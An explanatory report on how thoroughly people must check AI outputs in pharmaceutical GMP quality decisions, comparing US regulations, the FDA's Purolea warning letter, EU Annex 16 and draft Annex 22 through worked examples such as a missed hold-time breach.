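# Human verification of AI outputs in pharmaceutical quality decisions

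## What is a GMP quality decision, and where does AI enter it?

In human verification, a named person at a drug manufacturer checks what an AI system has reported or drafted before the company relies on it. Pharmaceutical quality decisions fall under good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in US texts), the rules for making medicines consistently and to their specification. A GMP quality decision determines whether a material, document or batch is fit for use. These decisions include whether to accept a delivery of an ingredient, approve a procedure, rate a departure from procedure as minor or critical, or release a batch for sale.

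People make most of these decisions from documents, because nobody can tell by looking at a vial whether its contents are sterile. Manufacturers have begun to use AI to read the documents, sort the problems recorded in them, inspect filled units and draft new procedures. People remain responsible for the decisions, but this doesn't settle how much they must examine themselves, or whether they may examine less when the AI has found nothing wrong.

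### From production to release

In an invented example, operators make a batch of 20,000 vials of an injectable medicine. They weigh, mix and filter the ingredients, then fill and seal the vials. They enter each step in the batch record, which documents in full how the batch was made, tested and packed. US rules list what this record must contain. The list, printed just before *§ 211.192 Production record review* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes any sampling, any investigation, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. If automated equipment performs the step, the record must still name the person who checked it. The list was last amended in 2008, so this requirement was in place well before AI reached the factory.

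Meanwhile, a laboratory tests samples of the batch against its specification, the set of limits that the product must meet. Staff must also record and assess every deviation, which is a departure from an approved procedure or limit, and investigate it where needed. For example, a filling line may stop for forty minutes, or a mixing tank may run two degrees too warm. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the current online text of the US rule, requires an investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the established range. The investigation must extend to other batches that may share the problem, including batches of other products.

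In the United States, the quality unit then reviews all of these production and control records before the batch ships. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives this unit the duty and authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, in-process materials and finished drugs, as well as every procedure and specification that affects the product's identity, strength, quality or purity.

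The European Union also requires an individual, the Qualified Person (QP), to certify each batch before release. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides release into a check of the batch's manufacture and testing, the QP's certification, and the transfer to saleable stock. The batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine until the QP certifies it. The QP is responsible for the individual batch, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine) has ultimate responsibility for the product over its lifetime.

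AI enters a process in which the QP who certifies a batch already depends on the work of others. Few QPs read everything themselves, and Annex 16 does not require them to. They must personally ensure three formal points: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. For 21 further points, including the completeness of the records, QPs remain responsible but may delegate the tasks, provided that they have "on-going assurance" that this reliance is well founded. *Batch Record*, a news item from a GMP training body, suggests one such arrangement, in which assistants go through critical issues with a checklist.

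### Why tests on samples cannot replace the records

It would be simpler to skip the paperwork and test the product. But many tests destroy the vial, so the laboratory can examine only a few. Suppose that 1 vial in 100 is contaminated and an analyst tests 20 vials drawn at random, with a method that never errs. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 20, about 82%, and the analyst would most likely pass the batch. For a 95% chance of catching even one bad vial, the analyst would have to open 299. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from an official sampling plan.)

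A larger sample would not solve the whole problem, because a test measures only what the analyst chose to measure. An assay for strength will not show that an ingredient came from an unapproved supplier or that an operator skipped a check on a filter.

Annex 16 accordingly treats complete records, test data within specification and sufficiently completed investigations as separate conditions for certification. Its section on unexpected deviations covers batches that have met their registered specifications. The QP may consider certifying such a batch, but only with a thorough investigation and a risk assessment which concludes that the deviation's effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. For biological medicines, the assessment must also account for unexpected effects of departing from the approved process. Good test results alone are therefore not enough for certification. Laboratory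 testing may not catch an error in the records, so much depends on the person or AI system that reads them.

### Where AI enters

The best regulatory evidence on current uses in Europe is limited. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists applications that companies have discussed with EU regulators. Under manufacturing, it lists automated visual inspection, from a 2024 survey, and AI "used or explored" to support manufacturing and supply, from 2025. It also lists generative AI, which produces text or other content, as an aid to drafting regulatory submissions and technical documentation. The agency does not present the list as complete, and companies may discuss systems they have not installed, so the report does not show how many sites use each application.

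Arif Azad, director of engineering validation at Pfizer, describes software that helps people review batch records by flagging unusual entries, identifying gaps in the documentation or pointing reviewers to areas that need attention (*Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, interview in Pharmaceutical Online, August 2026). He wants companies to start with a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the model gives input and a person decides. His account covers what such tools may do and how companies should introduce them; it is not evidence that Pfizer uses them routinely. The research paper *From Paper to Structured JSON* (2026) concerns an earlier step, in which an AI workflow turns paper batch records into structured data. A digit misread at that stage could pass into every later check.

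Deviations arrive as written reports, so language software is well suited to processing them. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes models that group similar deviations, help to identify root causes and suggest corrective actions. The description is general and names no site, so the following example is hypothetical. An operator reports that a cold-room door stood open for 25 minutes. A model trained on the site's past reports, in which most door events were minor, classes this one as minor too, so it gets a short closure form instead of a full investigation. The temperature log, which nobody gave to the model, shows that the room exceeded its limit.

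Visual inspection differs because the AI examines the product itself. Some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled unit of an injectable medicine for defects such as particles and cracks. According to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, manual inspection can create a bottleneck, while conventional inspection software rejects many good units. The association expects deep learning, which learns to recognise defects from example images, to reduce these false rejects and the manual re-inspection, delays and wasted product they cause. A lower rate of false rejects is not evidence of how many defective units the system misses. However, Romero-Obon and colleagues report from the literature that deep learning systems also detect defects better than rule-based ones.

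The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US drug regulator to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, documents a case of AI drafting procedures and specifications. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create its specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, the templates from which a site makes its batch records. It had also distributed products without first validating its process, which means showing that the process reliably yields what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA cited the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without microbiological tests or a review of the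 batch records, so the letter is limited evidence about AI use at a well-run site. It does show how a person with no other source to check against can miss a requirement that an AI system omits.

European rules for these uses are still in draft. The proposed Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guidelines would exclude generative AI from critical GMP applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, shows that the agency was reconsidering this exclusion after a public consultation. The agency asked experts how much human oversight, and in what form, a site would still need with technical guardrails in place, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The annex is expected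 to be published in early 2027, according to minutes of a June 2026 meeting at the agency (European Medicines Agency, 2026).

### Four outcomes of an AI check

When an AI system checks an item, such as a batch record page or a filled vial, it either flags a problem or clears the item. The item may or may not contain a real error, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The item contains a real error | The item contains no error |
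|---|---|---|
| The AI flags it | Correct flag | False alarm |
| The AI clears it | Missed error | Correct clearance |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a checker detects, calculated as correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags and missed errors. The term applies to human checkers too.

Sensitivity, the share of faulty records that the AI flags, matters more than overall accuracy. In an invented example, 20 of 500 batch records contain a real error. The AI flags 18 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, and raises false alarms on 24 of the 480 error-free records. It judges 474 of the 500 records correctly, an accuracy of 94.8%. Software that cleared every record without reading it would be 96% accurate but have a sensitivity of zero.

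The reviewer receives 42 flagged records, and anyone who opens them can soon tell the 18 real errors from the 24 false alarms. The false alarms waste time, but they are corrected because a person checks the evidence for each one. The other 458 records are marked as clear. Two of them contain errors, but they look the same on the screen as the 456 that do not, so nothing prompts a person to check them. The site also cannot calculate the AI's sensitivity from its daily output, because the formula requires the number of missed errors, which nobody knows until someone examines cleared records or a complaint comes in from the market.

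Researchers can measure sensitivity by planting errors, so that they know the true total. No sensitivity figure is publicly established for AI systems that read GMP records, but tests on other documents show that it can vary widely. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested the free version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on supply-chain and medical documents with planted errors. The model found 18 of 30 errors across two small batches of documents and 4 of 144 across six larger ones. The paper attributes the drop to batch size, but the number of documents alone can hardly explain it, because the larger batches held eight documents each, only one more than a supply-chain batch in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. In the larger batches, the model listed other items in place of the planted errors. A reviewer would have received a report that looked thorough but was full of false alarms, with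 nearly every real error among the cleared material.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested a language model in a similar role, checking data that people had extracted from published studies. The data contained some deliberate errors. The model detected few of them, although it made some useful suggestions and wrote confident comments with page numbers. Neither experiment predicts how a system validated for one type of batch record would perform, but both show that reviewers can't reliably judge what an AI has missed from how its report looks.

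### Two ways to set the depth of a review

The depth of a review is how much of the underlying evidence the reviewer examines, and how closely. A site can set it before the AI processes a case, based on what is at stake in the decision and how well the model performed in testing. Azad likewise says that the level of control should match the risk to patients and product quality. IFPMA describes regulators moving towards the same idea under the name "model risk", which combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of that decision. For example, a site might require a person to read every sterilisation record in full but only lightly check an AI-written meeting summary.

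The depth of review can also depend on what the AI has just reported. When a tool flags the areas that need attention, it also implies that reviewers need not look at the rest. Review becomes contingent when its scope, depth or conclusion changes with the AI's finding in the case at hand. Azad's interview describes both matching controls to risk and using flags to direct reviewers. The two are easy to confuse because both are meant to focus human effort where the risk is. But a risk assessment made in advance is based on the stakes and the model's test record, whereas a flag is an output of the system under review.

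Two factories could use the same AI software but review batches differently. At the first, the reviewer reads the sterilisation record, the yield calculation and every deviation for each batch, whatever the AI has found. At the second, the reviewer opens only the flagged pages and signs if there are none. When a batch has many flags, the two reviewers may do much the same work. When the AI correctly clears a batch, the second factory saves several hours without missing anything. But if the AI clears a batch with an error in its sterilisation record, the first reviewer might find it, while the second would sign without opening the page.

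## What do regulators require a person to check?

Regulators have written few rules about AI, so a reviewer who signs for a batch without opening the pages the AI didn't flag has not clearly broken one. US regulations that predate these tools require the quality unit to review every production and control record, but they don't define a review. A draft EU annex on AI bases the amount of human checking on the importance of the process and how thoroughly the site has tested the model. None of these texts explicitly prohibits a person's review from depending on what the AI reported, but several of their requirements are hard to meet if it does.

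The texts also differ in legal force. Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations is binding law. An FDA warning letter describes violations at one company, and other companies study it to learn how the agency interprets the law. In the EU, directives and national laws bind manufacturers, while the GMP guidelines and their annexes explain how to comply. A draft annex is not binding, but companies rarely treat the adopted guidelines as optional because inspectors work from them.

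### The US regulations

The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), part 211 of Title 21, sets minimum requirements for making finished medicines. It covers computers but does not mention AI.

Under § 211.22, the quality unit has the authority to review production records "to assure that no errors have occurred", or that someone has fully investigated any that did. This covers any error in the records, including those that software didn't flag. The unit must also put its responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them. If a site's procedure requires reviewers to read the whole batch record, reading only the flagged pages violates the procedure and therefore the regulation, however good the software is.

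The site could rewrite the procedure so that reviewers need to read only flagged pages, but it would have to reconcile this change with § 211.192. That section requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before release, to determine compliance with all approved written procedures. A company could argue that its quality unit does this by using a well-tested tool and having people examine the exceptions, because § 211.192 assigns the task to a unit and doesn't specify that a person must read each page. The opposing argument is that a page hasn't been reviewed until a person has opened it.

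The rest of part 211 favours the stricter reading of § 211.192, although that section's own wording does not settle the dispute. Part 211 specifies the checks in which automated equipment may take over one person's part, and production record review is not one of them.

The rule for laboratory records is more exact. Under § 211.194(a)(8), a second person must sign or initial to show that "the original records have been reviewed for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards". The laboratory's records must include every calculation and all the graphs, charts and spectra from its instruments. An AI summary of a test is not an original record. Suppose an analyst tests a sample twice, it fails once, and the analyst reports only the passing result. Every number in the report is within its limit, so a model that checks only the report would miss the failed run. A second person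 who opens the instrument data can see both runs.

Section 211.68 covers computers and other automated equipment. A manufacturer may use any such system that performs its function satisfactorily, but staff must routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written programme. The manufacturer must also check the accuracy of the records and data that go into and come out of a computer system. The degree and frequency of these checks depend on "the complexity and reliability of the computer or related system".

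This provision is the closest the US regulations come to a rule on how thoroughly a person must check computer output. The complexity and reliability it refers to are properties of the system, which a site can assess before the system processes a batch. A report of "no discrepancies" for a batch changes neither. A site might use the provision to justify lighter checks of a simple, reliable system, but would struggle to use it to justify lighter checks of one batch because the system had cleared that batch.

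Automated equipment may also replace one of two people in certain checks. Normally, when an operator weighs out an ingredient, a second person examines each container to confirm that the quality unit has released the ingredient, that the weight matches the batch record, and that the container is properly identified. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough, but that person must still confirm all three points. Whenever equipment replaces a person in this way, § 211.68(c) also requires one person to check "that the equipment properly performed the operation".

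| Task | People required without automation | People required with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing ingredients, § 211.101(c) | A second person examines each container | One person confirms the same points |
| Adding ingredients, § 211.101(d) | One person adds, another verifies | One person verifies |
| Calculating yield, § 211.103 | One person calculates, another independently verifies | One person independently verifies |
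| Cleaning and maintaining major equipment, § 211.182 | Those who did the work and those who double-checked it sign the log | The person who verified the work signs the log |
| Reviewing laboratory records, § 211.194(a)(8) | A second person reviews the original records | No reduction |
| Preparing master records, § 211.186 | One person prepares and signs, another independently checks and signs | No reduction |
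| Reviewing production records, § 211.192 | The quality unit reviews and approves all records | No reduction |

The regulations let automated checks replace some human work in labelling. A site may use electronic equipment to examine every label on a packaging line. If it does so for cut or roll labels, it no longer has to reconcile the number of labels issued with the number used. This exemption depends on the inspection method, not on the results for a particular batch. Staff must still look at a representative sample of the finished units.

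The regulations treat clean reports from suppliers similarly. A manufacturer may accept a supplier's report of analysis in place of its own tests of an ingredient's purity, strength and quality. It must still run at least one specific identity test itself, even when the report shows no problems, and it must validate the supplier's results at appropriate intervals. Nothing in part 211 extends this arrangement to AI findings, but the arrangement is an established legal model for relying partly on someone else's report.

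Part 211 also requires people to review batches that raised no concern. At least once a year, the manufacturer must evaluate each product's quality standards, and its procedures must include a review of a representative number of batches, "whether approved or rejected". This review could uncover an error that an AI system missed, but it covers only some batches, and patients may already have used the medicine by then.

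### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA's letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that used AI agents to write its quality documents, is the agency's most direct application of these rules to AI. *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence*, based on Global Key Solutions' search of the agency's letters for "artificial intelligence", identifies it as the first from the FDA's drug centre to name AI as a contributing factor in an adulteration finding for a finished medicine. Earlier AI-related letters dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device under FDA oversight, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' post *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

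FDA investigators inspected the site from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency issued the letter on 2 April 2026. It cited the company under § 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. The FDA wrote that a company that uses AI to draft such documents must review them to ensure that they are accurate and "actually compliant with CGMP".

A reviewer can check the accuracy of a draft specification by comparing its figures with the data behind them. Checking compliance requires knowing the regulations, because a draft can omit a required step even if every sentence in it is correct. Purolea, for example, had not carried out process validation, which is required, because its AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA linked that failure to § 211.100, the section on production and process controls.

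The FDA's broadest demand in the letter applies if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work. An authorised human representative of its quality unit must then have "reviewed and cleared" any output or recommendation from an AI agent. ("Cleared" here means that a person approved the output, not that an AI reported no problems.) This goes further than § 211.22(c), which covers only procedures and specifications. "Any output" would also include a flag on a batch record, a risk class for a deviation, or a report of no discrepancies. For this demand, the FDA relied on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if its manufacture doesn't conform to CGMP. It also referred to §§ 211.22 and 211.100.

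Taken literally, the FDA's demand would require someone to look at records that the AI has cleared, because a reviewer can confirm a report of no discrepancies only by checking the batch record. The FDA did not say this explicitly, and it did not specify how many pages to review, what sampling rate to use or how to judge whether a review is adequate. A quality unit whose staff glanced at each AI report and signed it could therefore claim to have reviewed and cleared the output.

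Purolea is also a poor basis for inferring a standard for well-run manufacturers. Besides its failures involving AI, the insects and the missing microbiological tests, the company had relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it had not adequately tested its ingredients for identity. Its quality unit had not ensured that procedures existed or that staff followed them. The FDA also classed two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs. Purolea had already stopped making drugs when the letter arrived, so the instructions on AI apply to it only if it starts again.

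Lawyers have mostly interpreted the letter as ordinary enforcement. James Boiani of Epstein Becker Green, interviewed in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, called it a traditional action over missing oversight by a quality unit. In his view, the case stood out because software had replaced people. Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper told the same outlet that the FDA expects companies to validate AI for each specific GMP use, and that they cannot rely solely on its output to affirm compliance or safety. An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, did not read the letter as opposition to AI.

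### Later statements and guidance from the FDA

Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), later repeated the demand in stronger terms. His remarks appear in the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) and were first reported by the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis said that the human representative must be an expert and must review the output before anyone acts on it. He described over-reliance as treating AI as "a substitute for human expert judgment, regulatory knowledge, or quality oversight", and said that the agency would consider it a CGMP violation.

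In the earlier cold-room example, the model rated the deviation "minor", which led to a short closure form. If the workflow assigns that form automatically, the site has acted on the AI's output before any person has reviewed it. A signature on the completed form would then come too late to meet the condition Davis described.

An official's statement to the press has less authority than a warning letter, and neither can change the regulations. Davis also did not say how closely the expert must look. In January 2026, before the Purolea letter, Tina Kiang of the FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality told a conference that people are ultimately responsible for decisions based on AI outputs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*). But this responsibility does not determine how closely they must review the outputs, because a person who signs for fifty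 pages is fully responsible for them even without having read them.

The National Law Review article considers how much review the FDA requires. One possibility is a "reasonable basis" standard, under which companies would review less as they showed a tool to be more reliable. The article argues that until the FDA clarifies this, quality staff have little incentive to reduce their review, because they could be held responsible for violations.

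FDA guidance has not settled what a person must check. According to *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, a scholarly review, the agency sought comments on AI in drug manufacturing through a discussion paper in March 2023. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, with a seven-step method for assessing a model's credibility. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists this guidance as still a draft in September 2026 and notes that it excludes AI used for operational efficiencies. That exclusion might cover a tool that only saves reviewers' time, but it would be harder to apply to a tool whose errors could lead to the release of a defective batch.

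The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also published ten joint principles of good AI practice on 14 January 2026. The principles, which are not regulations, are meant to guide the use of AI to generate evidence across all phases of a drug's life cycle (FDA, 2026). Three weeks later, industry associations told European regulators that they needed practical guidance beyond high-level principles, including templates, checklists and examples, according to EMA meeting notes (2026). The regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because many issues depend on context.

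### What a Qualified Person may take from others

The EU's directive on human medicines makes the QP legally responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with the law and the marketing authorisation. Annex 16 to the GMP guidelines explains how the QP can do this without personally performing every check. QPs must personally ensure three formal points, none of which requires reading the batch record, and they may delegate the tasks that do.

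Annex 16 allows delegation to appropriately trained personnel or third parties. AI software is not a trained employee, and calling it a third party would be hard to justify. A site can more plausibly treat it as a tool that its staff use. The QP then relies on those staff and the site's quality system and, as described earlier, needs "on-going assurance" that this reliance is well founded.

Two sites could send a QP identical summaries with no open discrepancies. At the first site, trained staff have read the records and used the AI as an additional check. At the second, staff have opened only the pages the AI flagged, so only the AI has read most of the record. The QP needs different evidence to trust each summary. For the second, it would have to include how many errors the AI misses, because no person has read the pages it cleared. Annex 16 does not list such evidence, but a QP could hardly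 claim assurance about the cleared pages without ever having asked how the site reviews them.

### What draft Annex 22 would require

The draft *Annex 22* would add rules specifically for AI to the EU guidelines. EMA's inspectors' working group wrote it with PIC/S, an international scheme through which medicines inspectorates cooperate. Most of the draft's six pages cover how a site tests and monitors its models, but several clauses affect the people who use them.

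The draft covers only models that have learned from data and that a site uses in critical GMP applications. Such a model must not keep learning while in use, and it must always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and advises against using them in critical applications. In non-critical applications, qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable for the intended use.

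Under these terms, a site should not use a large language model to decide whether a batch record supports release, because the result directly affects product quality. A fixed image model that inspects vials could qualify, as could a fixed classifier that rates deviations, if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same report. The draft's firmest statement of human responsibility, which contains the word "always", therefore applies to the less critical uses. For critical uses, the clauses on human review are conditional.

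Clause 3.3 applies when a person uses a model's output to make a decision and the site has reduced its testing of the model. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the site should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. A site that counts on a person to catch the model's errors therefore cannot rely on a signature alone and has to monitor that person's work.

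Under **Clause 4.3**, a model should perform at least as well in testing as the process it replaces. For example, if experienced staff find 85 of 100 errors planted in old batch records, a model replacing them would have to find at least 85%. The site must therefore know how well its staff perform, which it may never have measured.

But this comparison doesn't cover how the remaining reviewers' work changes. Suppose the model finds 90 of the 100 errors and passes. If reviewers now open only the flagged pages, the site can detect at most 90% of the errors, because nobody checks the other pages for errors the model missed. The model has met its acceptance criterion, but the site hasn't measured how many errors reviewers would have found on those pages.

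**Clause 9.2** recommends a threshold so that a model answers only when suitable. A confidence score indicates how strongly a model favours its answer. If the score is very low, the site should consider whether the model should mark the case "undecided" instead of making a potentially unreliable prediction. Presumably a person would then decide, although this is not in the clause.

Under the clause, the AI's result can affect how the site handles a particular case. A low score can trigger human review, but the clause has no provision for skipping that review when the score is high. The threshold also does not catch confident errors. If the model classifies a serious temperature excursion as a routine door event with a score of 0.98, it will not mark the case "undecided".

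**Clause 10.5** comes closest to the principle that review should not depend on AI findings. Like clause 3.3, it applies where a person makes the decision and the site has reduced its testing of the model. The site should keep records of this process. This "may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", depending on how critical the process is and how much the site has tested the model.

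A site knows the criticality of the process and the level of testing before the model processes a batch, and the AI finding changes neither. "Every output" includes reports of no problem, and "consistent" suggests that reviewers should check those reports as carefully as flags. The clause is still a weak basis for a general rule because it uses the phrase "may imply" and applies only where the site has reduced its testing. Reviewing an output also does not necessarily mean examining the evidence behind it, so a reviewer could consistently read every AI report without opening a batch record.

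The largest gap is that neither clause 3.3 nor clause 10.5 requires any particular review when a person makes the final decision with the help of a model that the site has fully tested. The drafters seem to have regarded human review mainly as compensation for limited testing. That makes sense if a test can establish how the model will perform on later batches. It is less convincing for rare errors, because a test set may contain too few examples to measure how often the model misses them. The draft addresses this problem in its testing rules, under which test data should cover rare variations and each subgroup should be large enough for adequate statistical confidence.

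The draft does require independence in model testing. People who have had access to the test data should not help train or validate the same model. If an organisation cannot keep these roles apart, anyone who may have seen the test data should work on training or validation only when paired with a colleague who has not. The draft also suggests having several experts independently verify the correct answers in the test data. It includes no similar precautions for the person who reviews the model's output in daily use, such as having that person examine the evidence before seeing the AI's answer.

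The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presents the draft Annex 22 alongside draft revisions of Chapter 4 (documentation) and Annex 11 (computerised systems). The changes to Annex 11 would include stronger controls on audit trails and electronic signatures. An audit trail logs who did what in a system and when, so it could help an inspector see whether a reviewer opened the underlying record before signing, but not how carefully the reviewer read it. The Commission summarises the human element of Annex 22 as "procedures for human review when necessary", which leaves the site to decide when review is necessary.

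### The consultation, the workshop and the current status

The EU and PIC/S published the three drafts on 7 July 2025 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). EMA told industry in February 2026 that Annex 22 had received about 1,300 comments.

Some of these comments concerned how the annex should handle risk. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering asked the drafters to clarify that quality risk management, the established GMP method for matching controls to risk, applies to AI. The draft already calls for risk-based activities, but the society wanted it to refer to existing guidelines. At the February meeting, industry associations also asked for more flexibility, including possible use of generative AI in critical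 applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position on the request but promised to pass it on to the people revising the annex.

EMA then invited experts to the workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled 35 minutes on the first day for "Human Oversight & Accountability", followed by 20 minutes of questions. Speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics. On the second day, the drafting group was to review the contributions in a closed session.

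The European Medicines Agency asked what level and form of oversight a site would still need with guardrails in place, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked how a site should escalate a case when guardrails fail or detect uncertainty, and about high-risk areas where deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. The question about high-risk areas is close to the problem of an error on a page that the AI has cleared, where no uncertainty has been detected and nothing prompts an escalation. In its published questions, the agency did not directly ask how much a person should examine in that situation.

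The agency expected the workshop to produce a report, but the event's web page still did not have one in late July 2026. The annex has also been delayed. In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, but by 16 June it expected to do so in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). The software vendor Scilife reports that, under their work plan, the inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would be consistent with the later date.

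According to the June minutes, participants also planned a discussion with GMP experts to align the annex with forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. Separately, a proposed European Biotech Act would require EMA to develop guidance on AI at several stages of a medicine's life, including manufacturing. The annex's clauses on human review could therefore change before adoption, and a site that designs its procedures around the 2025 draft should expect to revise them.

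### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it names automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the system's output. The article does not specify how much of the underlying evidence they must examine when the system reports no problem.

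Article 14 is unlikely to apply to most systems that read batch records. The Act defines high-risk systems largely by listing regulated products and sensitive uses, and neither medicines manufacturing nor GMP record review is a listed category. The article could apply to an AI system used as a safety component of a filling-line machine, because the Act covers certain machinery. Article 14 is therefore useful as a description of the risk, but it is not a general legal basis for requiring an independent review of every batch record.

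### How the rules apply to a review of flagged pages only

The table applies each text to the second factory in the earlier example, where reviewers open only the flagged pages.

| Text | Legal force | Would opening only flagged pages be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| § 211.194(a)(8), laboratory records | Binding US law | No. A second person must review the original records |
| § 211.192, production records | Binding US law | Doubtful. The quality unit must review all records, but the section does not define a review |
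| § 211.68(b), computer output | Binding US law | Only if the site can justify its level of checking by the system's complexity and reliability |
| Purolea letter | FDA enforcement against one company | Doubtful. A person must review any output, which would include a report of no discrepancies |
| Annex 16 | EU guidance | Only if the QP has continuing assurance that reliance on the AI and the staff is well founded |
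| Draft Annex 22 | No force yet | Not with a large language model. Possibly with a fixed, fully tested model |

The requirement is clearest for laboratory records, because § 211.194 specifies who must review them and what that person must look at. For production records, a company would have to persuade an inspector that software can do part of the quality unit's review, even though part 211 lists the checks in which automation may replace a person and doesn't include this one. The first factory would not have to make that argument for the records a person reads for every batch, but it would still have to explain how its quality unit reviews the rest of the batch record, since § 211.192 covers all of it.

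## What does it take to verify an AI output?

The FDA's instructions to Purolea don't specify what a reviewer must do before signing. The reviewer might read the output, judge whether it is plausible, compare it with the source records, or redo the assessment from those records. The signature looks the same in every case, but each method can catch different errors.

| What the reviewer does | Errors this can catch | Errors this can miss |
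|---|---|---|
| Reads the output | Wrong batch number, missing sections, contradictions in the text | Anything false but clearly written |
| Judges whether it is plausible | Claims that conflict with what the reviewer knows about the product or site | False claims that fit expectations |
| Compares its statements with the source records | False, distorted or unsupported statements | Problems that the output doesn't mention |
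| Redoes the assessment from the source records | Omissions and wrong conclusions | Errors in the records themselves, and the reviewer's own mistakes |

In the opinion article *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer at France's public finance directorate, argues that people under time pressure tend to stop checking an AI output once it seems plausible. He offers no data, but attributes this to the fluency of AI text and to institutions that reward people who approve quickly. He still considers the plausibility check legitimate because it catches obvious errors and contradictions of known facts.

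Reading an AI output without checking it against its source does not catch a false statement that sounds right. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* includes an example from a simulated patient record. An AI summary attributed an increase in a diabetes drug's dose to worsening blood sugar control. That is a common reason, so a clinician would have had little cause to doubt it. But a clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would have shown whether control was worsening.

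### A hold time across two pages

In an invented example, a site limits the hold time, the wait between the end of mixing and the start of sterile filtration, to 24 hours because bacteria can multiply in the waiting solution. Page 31 of the batch record shows that mixing ended at 14:20 on 3 March, and page 47 shows that filtration began at 16:05 on 4 March. The solution waited 25 hours and 45 minutes, but nobody raised a deviation. Both entries are legible, signed and correct. The AI reported only "112 pages checked, no discrepancies."

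The reviewer can confirm by reading the report that it names the right batch and gives the right number of pages. If the scanner had skipped ten pages, the reviewer would have noticed from the page count.

The reviewer then considers whether the result is plausible. It is, because the site makes this product every week and most batches have no discrepancies. A false clean report is more believable at sites where problems are rarer.

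The report is difficult to compare with the record because it contains no statements about particular pages. Suppose the software also lists its checks with page references: the end of mixing is recorded and signed on page 31, and the start of filtration is recorded and signed on page 47. The reviewer opens both pages and confirms both statements, but this doesn't reveal the long hold time between the two steps.

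To redo the assessment, the reviewer starts from the limits in the approved procedure, including the 24-hour hold. The reviewer finds the two times, subtracts one from the other, and raises a deviation. This method can also fail. A reviewer who overlooks the change of date would calculate a wait of 1 hour and 45 minutes. If the operator had written down the wrong start time, the reviewer might not find the error from the batch record alone, but could find it by checking the filtration equipment's electronic log.

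### Correctness and completeness

In the hold-time example, every statement in the list of checks was correct, but the list was incomplete. An output is correct if what the AI reported is true, and complete if it left out nothing that matters.

Citations to source pages help a reviewer check correctness because they show where to look. They do little to help check completeness, since an AI system can't cite the page of a problem it didn't detect. For a record with 1,500 entries, a report of "no discrepancies" is true only if none of them breaks a requirement, alone or in combination with others. A reviewer can test this only by examining entries the report doesn't mention.

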